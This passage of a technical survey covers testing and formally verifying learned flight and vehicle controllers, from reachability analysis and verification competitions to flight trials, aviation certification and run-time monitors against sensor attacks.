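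Pomalapally and colleagues tested seven combined scenarios against four specifications and compared each of the 28 combined estimates with a direct estimate from 1,000 full runs. In 20 cases the two were within 0.05 of each other. The largest gap was 0.116, between a direct estimate of 0.310 and a combined one of 0.426. It occurred for a rule about sustained steering, in the scenario with a straight road followed by the other three pieces in random order. Sampling error in the direct estimate is about 0.03 either way, so it can't explain the gap. Pomalapally and colleagues attribute the gap to how the pieces join, since the method works poorly if cars rarely start one piece in the states in which they leave the previous one.

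Errors of a few percentage points are tolerable when a developer is comparing early designs, but they are far too large for estimating a failure probability of 0.1 per cent. The main advantage of the combined estimates is speed. With a limit of 15 minutes, they were off by 0.029 on average, compared with 0.039 for the direct estimates. When the 15 minutes were divided among the four pieces, the two methods were equally accurate, so the benefit comes from reusing the same runs in many scenarios.

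The method assumes that the controller acts only on the current state. Several of the robust policies described earlier also use past observations, so a tester would have to include their memory in the state. The tester would also have to include the memory of an attacker who watches during one piece of a flight and attacks in the next.

### When the attacker chooses

The weather doesn't depend on which controller is flying, but an attacker's choice can. Let $f(\lambda)$ be the probability that Seo's method produces a failing controller under attack gain $\lambda$, with the exploration noise and the starting attitude left to chance. A test that draws λ evenly from its range estimates the average of $f$, whereas an attacker who knows the system can aim for the maximum:

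$$P_{\text{random}} = \frac{1}{0.4}\int_{-0.2}^{0.2} f(\lambda)\,d\lambda, \qquad P_{\text{chosen}} = \max_{-0.2\,\le\,\lambda\,\le\,0.2} f(\lambda)$$

Suppose the method always fails when λ is between -0.200 and -0.199 and never fails otherwise. A random λ then has a 0.25 per cent chance of causing a failure, and 1,000 random tests have an 8 per cent chance of finding no failures. An attacker needs only one value of λ from that band to succeed every time, and more random tests can only show that any such band must be narrower.

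With only one number to vary, a tester could do 1,000 runs at each of 41 evenly spaced values of λ. To say anything about the values in between, the tester would need a limit on how quickly $f$ can change, and nobody has one for a learner that may suddenly stop converging. An attacker who can also change λ once a minute during the 1,200-second recording has 95 trillion possible sequences to choose from, even with only five levels.

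The tester then has to search for harmful attacks. An attacker has no reason to prefer likely disturbances, so adaptive stress testing would need to drop its reward for likelihood and search for any failure within the attacker's limits. The tester should then repeat the most harmful attack under fresh random conditions, because the worst of many noisy results is partly due to chance.

| Result | How a tester obtains it | What it implies about the worst permitted attack |
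|---|---|---|
| Average | Draws attacks at random and counts failures | At least this harmful |
| Worst found | Searches for the most harmful attack and repeats it | At least this harmful, and usually a closer estimate |
| Proven worst case | Calculates a limit that covers every permitted attack | At most this harmful, if the model is right |

The first two results can differ widely. The simulated two-legged runner described earlier coped with random sensor errors but went backwards under a learned attack with the same limit.

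## Proving properties over whole sets of states

A proof can cover every state and every disturbance within stated limits, including combinations that nobody has simulated. For example, an invented plant with one state follows $x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.5u_t$, and the policy $u = -x$ halves any deviation at each step without an attack. If an attacker can multiply each command by a different number between 0.8 and 1.2, the deviation shrinks to between 0.4 and 0.6 of its size at every step. After ten steps less than 1 per cent remains, whatever the attacker did. Checking this by simulation, with only five levels of attack, would take almost 10 million runs, one for each ten-step sequence.

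That proof is short because the whole loop fits in one line of algebra. For a learned policy and an aircraft, a computer has to work out the bounds, which are usually wider than the true range.

### Following a set through the loop

The *reachable set* contains all the states that the closed loop can enter from a given set of starting states. Computing it exactly is rarely possible, so verification tools compute an *enclosure*, a simpler shape, such as a box, that is certain to contain it. They work step by step:

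1. Enclose the starting states, for example every bank angle between -30 and 30 degrees.
2. Bound the commands that the policy can give anywhere in the enclosure.
3. Use the plant's equations to enclose every state that can follow, under any permitted disturbance.
4. Check whether the new enclosure touches the unsafe region. If it doesn't, go back to step 2 with the new enclosure.

If no enclosure touches the unsafe region before the time limit, no real run can reach that region in that time. If an enclosure does touch it, the result is "unknown", because the enclosure may contain states that the plant never enters.

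Enclosures can grow very quickly. Suppose the policy above is a small neural network, $u = -\mathrm{relu}(x) + \mathrm{relu}(-x)$, where $\mathrm{relu}(z)$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and zero otherwise. This is still $u = -x$, but a tool that bounds one operation at a time cannot use that fact. For $x$ in $[-1,1]$, each relu lies in $[0,1]$, so the tool bounds $u$ by $[-1,1]$. Adding half of that range to the range of $x$ gives an enclosure of $[-1.5,1.5]$, although the true next set is $[-0.5,0.5]$.

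The range for $u$ is exact. The error comes from the addition, which allows $x=1$ to occur with $u=1$, although the policy would command $-1$ there. Each further step makes the box 1.5 times as wide, so a loop that halves its error seems to diverge. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, identifies this compounding as a fundamental challenge in analysing feedback loops that contain neural networks.

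A *linear relaxation* preserves some of the connection between $x$ and $u$ by bounding each relu with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. On $[-1,1]$, $\mathrm{relu}(x)$ lies below $(x+1)/2$ and above $\alpha x$, for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 1$, and the same lines for $\mathrm{relu}(-x)$, the command satisfies

$$-1.5x - 0.5 \;\le\; u \;\le\; -1.5x + 0.5$$

The next state therefore lies between $0.25x - 0.25$ and $0.25x + 0.25$, which gives exactly $[-0.5, 0.5]$ over the whole range, while other slopes give looser bounds.

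| Method | Enclosure after one step | After ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | ±1.5 | ±58 |
| Linear bounds, α = 0 | ±1 | ±1 |
| Linear bounds, α = 0.5 | ±0.75 | ±0.056 |
| Linear bounds, α = 1 | ±0.5 | ±0.001 |
| True set | ±0.5 | ±0.001 |

Some tools search for good slopes automatically, which takes extra computation. Everett describes this as a general trade-off between speed and tightness. Plain intervals are fast to compute but loose, linear bounds are slower but often tighter, and more elaborate relaxations are slower still. Exact answers are possible for ReLU networks, but the problem is NP-complete and often takes too long to solve even for networks of moderate size.

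Splitting the starting set also helps, because $x$ and $u$ can't be as badly mismatched within a small piece. With $n$ equal pieces, plain intervals give an enclosure of $\pm(0.5 + 1/n)$ after one step, which is ±1 for two pieces and ±0.55 for twenty. But twenty pieces per state variable would mean 160,000 boxes for the four variables in Seo's Cessna task, and about 4 quadrillion for an aircraft model with twelve. Everett describes a strategy that needs less computation, which simulates sample points first and stops splitting any piece whose bounds are tight enough.

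### Aircraft in the verification competition

A yearly "friendly competition" at the ARCH workshop (Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems) runs such tools on closed loops with neural-network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of four tools on twelve benchmarks, five of which involve aircraft or spacecraft.

| Benchmark | States | Starting set | Time covered | Result in 2026 |
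|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 12 | Six states from 0 to 1, the rest at zero | 2 s | Violation found by three tools |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 3, plus the last advisory | A 4-foot range of relative altitude, at four climb rates | 10 s | Proved for one or two of the climb rates |
| Attitude control | 6 | 0.01 wide in each state | 3 s | Proved |
| Quadrotor | 12 | ±0.4 in six states, the rest at zero | 5 s | Proved by two tools |
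| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 36 by 36 metres, with a range of velocities | 40 s | Unsolved |

The airplane controller must keep the sideways position within one unit and the three attitude angles within one radian. When the tool JuliaReach started the airplane from the highest permitted value of every state variable, the airplane drifted too far sideways within 0.7 seconds. The same benchmark had already failed a year earlier, according to *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025). The counterexample is useful, but the model is much simpler than a Cessna. Mass, gravity and the moments of inertia are all set to 1, and the controller commands forces and moments directly, with no wings or control surfaces.

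The tool CORA combines falsification with proof. It first simulates random runs. If one breaks the specification, CORA recomputes that run with reachability analysis, because an ordinary simulation contains numerical errors and can't prove the violation. If no run fails, CORA tries to prove the specification.

The collision-avoidance benchmark is based on ACAS X, and its specification covers every acceleration the pilot might choose in response to an instruction. The tools simplified the problem by fixing this choice in advance. CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the system safe at two of the four climb rates for a pilot who always picks the middle acceleration, but at only one for a pilot who always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together. Neither result covers a pilot who switches between these two choices.

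On the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. CORA, which represents sets differently, took 33 seconds. JuliaReach succeeded only when the starting ranges were a hundredth as wide, although its simulations suggested that the controller was correct over the full ranges.

The competition also includes a cart-pole whose pole starts within about six degrees of upright, which is much easier than Seo's task of swinging it up from below. CORA still had to shrink the starting range of each state to 40 per cent of its original width, leaving about 2.6 per cent of the original volume. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes from frequent control steps. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second proof has 500 steps in which looseness can build up.

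How a controller is trained affects how easy it is to verify. For a robot that had to drive around an obstacle, the organisers supplied one network trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and one trained with a form of adversarial training that updates the weights on whole sets of states. CORA verified the first in 412 seconds and the second in 2.3 seconds, while JuliaReach could verify only the second.

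Small modelling choices can also change the result. immrax assumes the controller updates continuously, but in the benchmarks the controller updates at intervals. On a simple pendulum, immrax found a violation, while the other three tools proved that the specification holds.

None of the controllers has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. Sasaki and colleagues report that the verdicts were essentially the same in 2026 as in 2025, and that the main progress was in JuliaReach's speed.

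### Docking a spacecraft by induction and by certificate

The docking benchmark remains unsolved partly because its specification is nonlinear. It limits the spacecraft's speed according to its distance from the target, and computing each from its components requires squares and a square root. In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024), Mandal, Newell and colleagues worked on a smaller version. They cut the controller from 256 to 20 neurons per layer, replaced its activation functions with ReLUs, and changed the reward so that the spacecraft would fly more directly to its target.

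They first tried three kinds of reachability, and none gave a useful guarantee. Working forwards, they could not find a sequence of enclosures that ended entirely inside the docking region. Working backwards from that region, they struggled to find a large enough set of states that were certain to lead into it.

In the third attempt, Mandal and colleagues divided the states into cells and drew an arrow from one cell to another whenever some state in the first could reach the second. If the arrows never form a cycle and never leave the grid, every run must end at the target. But cycles can appear even when no real run loops. Suppose a deviation shrinks by 10 per cent per step and one cell covers 0.5 to 1. A deviation of 0.9 becomes 0.81 and stays in the cell, so the cell has an arrow to itself, although every real deviation leaves it within seven steps. The researchers kept finding cycles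 as they made the cells smaller, and every cell had a path off the grid.

*k-induction* starts from an arbitrary state and checks what must be true $k$ steps later, which avoids following a set all the way from start to target. Looking several steps ahead helps because a good controller can increase the deviations before reducing them. With the matrix $A_1$ from the switching example, the total of the two deviations can reach 2.5 times its original value after one step, but is at most 0.66 times that value after five.

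For the spacecraft, Mandal and colleagues measured distance from the target as $|x| + |y|$ and speed as $|\dot x| + |\dot y|$. They proved that from every state within 25 metres of the target in each direction, with each velocity component at most 0.2 metres a second, either the distance or the speed falls by at least a fixed amount within $k$ steps. The spacecraft must therefore move closer to its target at some point, because if the distance never fell, the speed would keep falling until it was negative, which is impossible.

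The verifier needed 71 subregions, with $k$ between 1 and 12. Half the subregions took less than two seconds each, but the slowest took 72 minutes. Those near the target were the hardest. The original, larger controller had failed this check. In one counterexample, it moved steadily away from the target for many steps before turning round.

The result still doesn't prove that the spacecraft docks, since it could approach a little and then retreat. Mandal and colleagues would also have to prove that once the spacecraft moves towards the target, it gets closer by some minimum amount within a limited number of steps. They left that to future work.

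They had more success with a *neural Lyapunov-barrier certificate*. This is a second neural network, $V$, which assigns a number to every state, a little like a height on a map. With constants $\alpha > \beta \ge \gamma$ and $\varepsilon > 0$, it must satisfy four conditions:

- $V \ge \gamma$ everywhere
- $V \le \beta$ at every starting state
- $V \ge \alpha$ at every unsafe state
- $V$ falls by at least $\varepsilon$ in one step from any state outside the goal where $V \le \beta$.

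During a run, $V$ starts at or below $\beta$ and keeps falling, so the run never reaches the unsafe states at $\alpha$. Because $V$ can't fall below $\gamma$, the run must reach the goal. For the one-state loop that halves its deviation, $V = |x|$ works. If the starting states are $|x| \le 1$, the unsafe ones $|x| \ge 2$ and the goal $|x| \le 0.1$, then $V$ falls by at least 0.05 at each step outside the goal. The loop is therefore guaranteed to reach the goal within 20 steps, although it actually needs only four.

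The verifier needs to check only one step at a time, so its errors don't compound as they do in reachability. Finding $V$ is the hard part. Mandal and colleagues trained it together with the controller by penalising violations of the conditions at sampled states. They then used a verifier to find states where a condition failed, added those states to the training data and retrained, repeating this until the verifier found none. This resembles retraining on the failures VerifAI finds, except that the loop ends with a proof. The companion paper, *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024), reports the resulting guarantee that the spacecraft docks and never breaks its speed limit on the way.

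Requiring $V$ to fall at every step rules out many good controllers. Long and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, relaxed this classical condition and certified the stability of policies trained on standard reinforcement-learning benchmarks. When they trained the controller and certificate together with a multi-step loss, they could certify a larger set of starting states than with the classical condition.

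Another approach is to limit the network's role in control. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) studies a docking controller in which a conventional linear regulator does the basic steering and a network adds a bounded correction.

### Certificates for a single decision

A *robustness certificate* concerns one decision of the policy. It guarantees that if the measured state $\tilde{x}$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the true state $x$, the command changes by at most $\delta$:

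$$\|\tilde{x} - x\| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \|\pi(\tilde{x}) - \pi(x)\| \le \delta$$

Proofs about a network in isolation are much easier than closed-loop proofs because they don't involve the plant. Researchers hold a separate competition for them. Eight teams entered in 2025, when there were 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

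A policy can have a perfect certificate and still be useless. Suppose the plant is $x_{t+1} = 1.1x_t + u_t$ and the policy always commands zero. False readings cannot change the command, so $\delta = 0$, but every deviation grows by 10 per cent per step. The policy $u = -0.6x$ has a worse certificate, $\delta = 0.6\varepsilon$, but it halves the deviation at each step when readings are accurate. If readings are wrong by up to $\varepsilon = 0.1$, its commands are wrong by up to 0.06, and the deviation eventually settles to within 0.12. The certificate gives the bound of 0.06 on command error, but the bound of 0.12 on deviation also depends on how the plant responds.

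In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) tried both kinds of proof on one controller. Their simulated drone is a centimetre-scale glider modelled on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber. It steers by shifting its centre of mass and should follow a straight line downwards. They trained two small networks to imitate a conventional controller, one of them with adversarial training added.

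The first proofs covered the network alone. One property was that whenever the drone is more than a certain distance above the line, the network commands it to pitch down. The smallest distance for which this could be proved was 46 units for the ordinary network and 30 for the adversarially trained one. For the matching property below the line, the smallest distance was 42 units for both networks. The training flights covered only about 41 units horizontally, so Kessler and colleagues consider these guarantees useless in practice.

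Kessler and colleagues then used CORA to analyse the drone and controller together. From a range of starting heights, the adversarially trained network always brought the drone to within 2 units of the line after 20 seconds, but the ordinary one missed this target. They caution that the adversarially trained network may simply have imitated the original controller better. The closed-loop guarantee is much tighter than the others, probably because it covers only states the drone can reach, while the checks on the network alone had to hold over the entire range of the training data.

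Even this result was hard to obtain. The aerodynamic equations have so many nonlinear terms that CORA could not process them until the researchers simplified the angle of attack. The enclosures then grew exponentially unless the researchers split the range of starting heights and used time steps of 0.01 seconds, and some computations took over eight hours. The starting set covers a range of values in only one of the six state variables, because widening more of them made the enclosures grow exponentially again. The model is also two-dimensional and does not include turbulence.

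### The Cessna policy

Seo's learned policy for the Cessna would be the easy part of a proof. A tool can bound each of its 16 basis functions over a box of states, multiply the bounds by the weights and add the results. For instance, if one function were pitch times roll rate, with pitch within ±0.2 and roll rate within ±0.5, its value would lie within ±0.1. The box must also include time, because the basis functions can depend on it, and the tool must account for the limit of 0.6 on each command, but neither requirement is a serious obstacle.

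The aircraft's dynamics are the obstacle, because X-Plane doesn't supply compact equations that a verifier could use in step 3. The enclosure would also need extra dimensions for airspeed, yaw rate, sideslip and any other variable that affects the aircraft's response but isn't a policy input.

An engineer could write a simpler model and add a disturbance large enough to cover its differences from X-Plane:

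$$x_{t+1} = \hat f(x_t, u_t) + w_t, \qquad \|w_t\| \le \bar w$$

Allowing for model error makes the enclosure larger. If the loop reduces a bank error by 10 per cent per step and the model may be wrong by half a degree per step, no proof can guarantee a final bank error below five degrees. The bound $\bar w$ also has to hold for every state in the enclosure, but comparing the model with X-Plane can check only some of them, so the proof would be exact but one of its premises would rest on sampling. For an attack in flight, the engineer could include every permitted attack gain in the same way as a disturbance, as in the example at the start of this section.

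Seo's random switching doesn't complicate such a proof, because the program stops switching before the learned policy flies. If it switched among four modes in flight, each set of states would have four possible successors at every step. A tool could enclose all four in one larger set instead of tracking every sequence of modes, but this makes the bound looser at each step.

A certificate that decreases in every mode would be better. In the plant whose deviation shrinks to 0.9 or 0.5 of its size, $V = |x|$ decreases in both modes, so the loop is safe under any switching order, even one that an attacker chooses. No such certificate exists for the pair of stable modes that become unstable when they alternate. That pair might still be mean-square stable at some switching rates, but this wouldn't rule out a harmful sequence.

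Each of these proofs would apply to only one set of weights. Seo's attack corrupts the training data, so each new recording can produce a different policy, and the engineer would have to repeat the proof for each policy. An attack during training wouldn't invalidate the proof, though, because it covers the weights the aircraft flies with, however they were learned.

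## From simulator to certified aircraft

Proofs and simulated tests apply to a model of the aircraft, and even a small difference between the model and the real aircraft can determine whether a deviation dies out.

### What a simulator leaves out

One such difference is timing. Seo's program exchanged data with X-Plane about every 0.1 seconds, and the interval varied with communication delay. Take an invented plant in which a command $u$ changes the deviation $x$ by $u$ per second. If the policy is $u = -12x$ and each command lasts 0.1 seconds, then

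$$x_{t+1} = x_t - 1.2\,x_t = -0.2\,x_t$$

and four fifths of the deviation disappears at every step. If each command takes effect one step late, the loop becomes

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - 1.2\,x_{t-1}$$

and the deviation swings from side to side, growing about 2.5 times larger every second. The gentler policy $u = -5x$ is stable in both cases, but without the delay it removes only half the deviation per step.

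Irregular timing also changes how much effect a command has. In this plant, a command that lasts 0.12 seconds instead of 0.1 has 20 per cent more effect, as it would under an attack gain of 0.2. The control loop would therefore behave differently if a policy fitted to X-Plane's timing ran on an aircraft's own computer, even a faster one.

*Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) shows how much else a careful model has to include. The team, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and Delft University of Technology, prepared a learned controller for a real Cessna Citation II. Their actuator model covers the air load on each control surface, the cables that move it, and the weights and springs attached to the pilot's column. They also filter the sensor signals to remove noise, which usually adds some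 delay.

The study's aerodynamic model is adjusted to flight-test data, but it treats the aircraft as rigid. A real fuselage bends, and a gyroscope mounted on it measures the bending as well as the rotation, so a fast controller can react to a vibration and make it stronger. The study also leaves out how the pilot and controller interact. A pilot who pulls on the yoke because the aircraft seems sluggish may be correcting the same error as the controller, and together they could overcorrect.

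### From simulation to a test track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* measured the gap for a self-driving car. In the scenario, the car turns right while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. VerifAI varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. The specification required the centres of the car and the pedestrian to stay more than 2.5 metres apart, and about 2 per cent of 1,294 simulated tests violated it.

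The researchers then picked seven tests and ran them 23 times on a track in California, with a real car and a pedestrian dummy on a motor-driven platform.

| Simulated result | Tests | Runs on the track | Runs with the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe tests | 3 | 10 | 9 |
| Safe by a wide margin | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The unsafe simulated results held on the track in 62.5 per cent of runs and the safe ones in 93.3 per cent. In one run the car hit the dummy. VerifAI was useful for choosing which tests to run on the track, where setting up took eight people half a day and each run took 10 to 15 minutes.

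Safe results in simulation are weaker evidence than they look. In simulation, 2 per cent of tests were unsafe. If 62.5 per cent of those are also unsafe in reality, a failure rate of only 1.3 per cent among the other tests would produce as many real failures. The five runs of clearly safe tests cannot rule out such a rate, because they exclude only rates above 45 per cent.

Some of the mismatch arose because the platform had no suitable automatic trigger, so someone started the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. The researchers therefore measured what had happened in four track runs and re-simulated each one five times. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not properly model a slight uphill slope. The worst deviations between track and simulation were about 5 to 11 metres or seconds, by a measure that combines errors in position and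 timing. The researchers concluded that the simulator was not yet accurate enough to provide guarantees about the real car.

The five repeated simulations also differed from one another, although the simulator was deterministic. The variation came from the driving software or from its unsynchronised connection to the simulator. Seo's connection to X-Plane had variable delays too, so repeating a Cessna test with identical settings might not have produced an identical flight.

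Recordings from the track also suggested why the car had behaved unsafely in six runs. In four of them, the planning software kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking. In another it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car, and in the collision it failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second.

### A learned controller on a real jet

The Citation II is a small jet certified under CS-25, the European specifications for large aeroplanes. Konatala and colleagues' controller starts with no model of the aircraft. It fits a linear model to the aircraft's latest responses, uses that model to estimate future costs, and works out small changes to the control surfaces. It can keep learning while following commands for how fast the aircraft should pitch or roll.

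The team wrote fifteen requirements and checked eleven. They did not check performance in wind and turbulence, response quality (such as overshoot), tolerance of an engine failure, or handling qualities. Turbulence had the strongest effect on the score in Seo's Cessna tests, so leaving it unchecked is a significant gap.

In simulation, tracking was worse at low airspeeds because the controller had no airspeed information. The team fixed this by adjusting the penalty on tracking errors according to dynamic pressure, which depends on airspeed and air density. They also used a genetic algorithm to search for the most harmful combination of model errors, allowing errors of up to 10 per cent in the aerodynamic coefficients and 5 centimetres in the centre of gravity, and then retuned the controller for that worst case. This is falsification followed by retraining, except that the team changed only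 a tuning parameter.

They had also planned to test the controller on the real-time system with a simulated aircraft, but the aircraft model wasn't available in a form they could connect to it. They went from software simulation to ground tests, in which they checked the sensor readings and sent dummy commands to the actuators, and then to flight.

The flights took place at altitudes of 2,000 to 3,650 metres. In the first successful trial, the elevator made a standard series of movements for 20 seconds while the program learned a model. The controller then trained for 40 seconds on automatic pitch commands. The program then froze the controller's parameters and tested it for another 40 seconds. In later trials, the controller learned throughout. The experimental fly-by-wire system that moved the control surfaces was certified, and the team monitored critical data live.

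| Campaign | Trials | Failed | Problems in the failed trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 8 | 4 | Model parameters with the wrong sign (two trials), oscillation in roll, departure from level flight |
| August 2023 | 13 | 1 | Departure from level flight after too short a learning phase |
| December 2023 | 15 | 2 | Flaps moved from 0 to 15 to 40 degrees and back while the controller was learning |

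The 29 successful trials include some with landing gear and flap changes partway through, and trials in the same configuration gave similar results. Konatala and colleagues call this the first demonstration of online reinforcement learning in the automatic flight control of an aircraft in this category. It shows that such a controller can work outside a simulator. But the standard for success was not very strict, since the team passed one trial despite an "oscillatory response". If each trial lasted 100 seconds, like the first successful one, all 36 would total one hour of flight, which is negligible next to the billions of hours in the earlier calculation.

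### A controller that keeps changing

Tests before a flight examine the controller as it is then, but a controller that learns in flight may be different a minute later. Suppose a plant follows $x_{t+1} = x_t + bu_t$ with $b = 1$, and the controller estimates $b$ as $\hat b$ and commands $u_t = -0.5x_t/\hat b$. The deviation $x_t$ halves at every step if $\hat b = 1$, but grows by half if $\hat b = -1$. A thousand good flights with $\hat b = 1$ are therefore no evidence about how the controller behaves with $\hat b = -1$. The Citation's controller twice learned parameters with the wrong sign.

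The Citation's model updates 1,000 times a second. At the nominal setting for pitch, each update multiplies the weight of older data by 0.99593, so a measurement from one second ago counts for less than 2 per cent as much as a new one. This lets the controller adapt quickly when the flaps move, but a second of uninformative or false readings could be enough to spoil a good model.

Engineers can test the learning process instead of a single policy, but then the whole history of a flight becomes a test condition, because the order of events matters. In the December trials, the controller coped with only slight oscillation when the flaps were set at 40 degrees beforehand. It also coped when they moved to 15 degrees and back while it was learning. But it failed both times the flaps went through 15 degrees to 40 and back.

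Seo's policy avoids this problem because it is fixed before flight. The Citation's controller learns from measured surface positions, so an attack that only scales the commands would corrupt its data less. But an attacker who falsifies sensor readings in flight would corrupt both the controller's current measurements and its training data.

### What the aviation rules cover

Konatala and colleagues reported in 2024 that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had not certified any adaptive flight-control system for use in US airspace. Rules for machine learning are still at an early stage in the US and Europe, and the first ones are for less critical systems.

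Aviation standards grade software and hardware from level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, to level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. A controller that moves the main control surfaces of a passenger aircraft normally belongs in level A. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will at first accept machine learning only below levels A and B, and only if it comes from offline supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with known answers before it enters service.

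In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) says it expects applicants to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, test the system's robustness and monitor it in service. In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications for systems that assist people (Level 1) or act under human oversight (Level 2). According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later. 120magl's *Christmas Challenge*, a company's summary of the draft, lists online learning and systems with "catastrophic failure potential" as excluded. The comment period closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments.

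In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper that extends its guidance to reinforcement learning and to Level 3 systems, which may operate with nobody present. Comments were due by 12 August. Concept papers are guidance and come before binding rules, so the draft doesn't yet give manufacturers a settled route to certification.

The FAA works project by project. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that its 2024 roadmap separates "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and that the first approvals will be for learned AI. In one early project, the FAA and Collins Aerospace agreed on how to show that a neural network complies with the rules. The network, classed at level D, only suggests cruising altitudes to the pilot.

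SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which both regulators could adopt. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. EUROCAE's *WG 114* page lists a separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, still in draft and due in June 2027.

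Seo's policy would count as "learned" under the FAA's distinction, but it comes from reinforcement learning and moves the main control surfaces, both of which complicate certification. The Citation's controller has the same two difficulties and also keeps learning. None of these documents yet offers a standard way to certify either controller for normal service.

### Random switching and repeatable behaviour

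Existing standards also assume that engineers specify a system's behaviour in advance and confirm it with deterministic tests. Konatala and colleagues' requirements included reproducibility, which they checked by comparing trials flown in the same configuration. A controller that switched modes at random in flight would probably fail such a comparison unless all its modes flew almost identically.

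Generating the switches from a secret seed would remove much of the conflict, because a tester could repeat a run and an accident investigator could reconstruct a flight. But the regulator would also need evidence about untested seeds. For the modelled aircraft, a certificate that decreases in every mode would provide that evidence.

Seo's controller avoids this problem in flight because its gains switch only during data collection. But under EASA's guidance, developers should trace each version of a model back to its data and training, so they would need to keep the seed and the sequence of gains with the recording.

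### A simpler controller in reserve

Engineers can also avoid having to prove a learned controller safe by adding a *run-time monitor*, which watches the aircraft and hands over to a simpler backup controller in time to prevent an accident. *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues, 2021) describes a formally verified version for collision avoidance. The backup takes over when the aircraft reaches a critical state, in which only a particular action will still prevent a collision.

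Suppose an aircraft must never bank more than 30 degrees. It rolls at no more than 10 degrees a second, and the backup needs at most one second to stop a roll. The monitor checks the bank every 0.1 seconds, so the aircraft can roll one degree further before the monitor reacts and ten more before the backup stops it. If the monitor hands control to the backup at 19 degrees, the bank therefore stays within the limit, whatever the learned controller does. The guarantee depends on the maximum roll rate, the backup's stopping time and the accuracy of the bank reading, but not on the learned weights, so it also holds for a controller that keeps learning.

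The guarantee covers safety but not whether the aircraft completes its task. Kouskoulas and colleagues warn that the two controllers can interfere with each other and stop the aircraft from progressing towards its goal. As with the alternating modes described earlier, switching between controllers could also destabilise the aircraft even if each is stable alone. The proof therefore has to cover the switching as well.

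An attack on the sensors can break the guarantee. If the reading is five degrees too low, the monitor hands over to the backup at a true bank of 24 degrees, and the aircraft may reach 35. Moving the handover point to a reading of 14 degrees restores the guarantee for errors of up to five degrees, but takes control from the learned policy more often. If the attacker replays old readings from level flight, the monitor never hands over, wherever the threshold is. The attacker can also force a handover by faking a steep bank, and the backup would then roll a level aircraft into a real bank to correct the false one.

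Attacks on the commands are sometimes easier to include. A small, constant attack gain resembles a change in the strength of the controls, so it may stay within the error limits that Raguse and colleagues' safety filter relies on. If the attacker switches the gain on suddenly, the error changes faster than those limits allow.

A monitor can be learned, but a learned monitor loses the guarantee. In *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020) trained a detector to recognise states from which a policy would fail, and a second policy to take over in those states. On a simulated F-16, random changes to the aircraft's state caused a safety violation in 0.01 per cent of cases, and a guided search raised this to 2.6 per cent. The defence had a success rate of 96.4 per cent. But these attacks moved the aircraft itself, as a gust might, and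 the detector received the aircraft's true state. The result therefore doesn't show how the defence would cope with false readings, which could mislead the detector and both policies at once.

A separate set of sensors, connected only to the monitor and the backup, would protect the aircraft better. An attacker who could falsify only the learned controller's readings might still make it fly badly, but the monitor would receive the true bank angle and switch to the backup in time.
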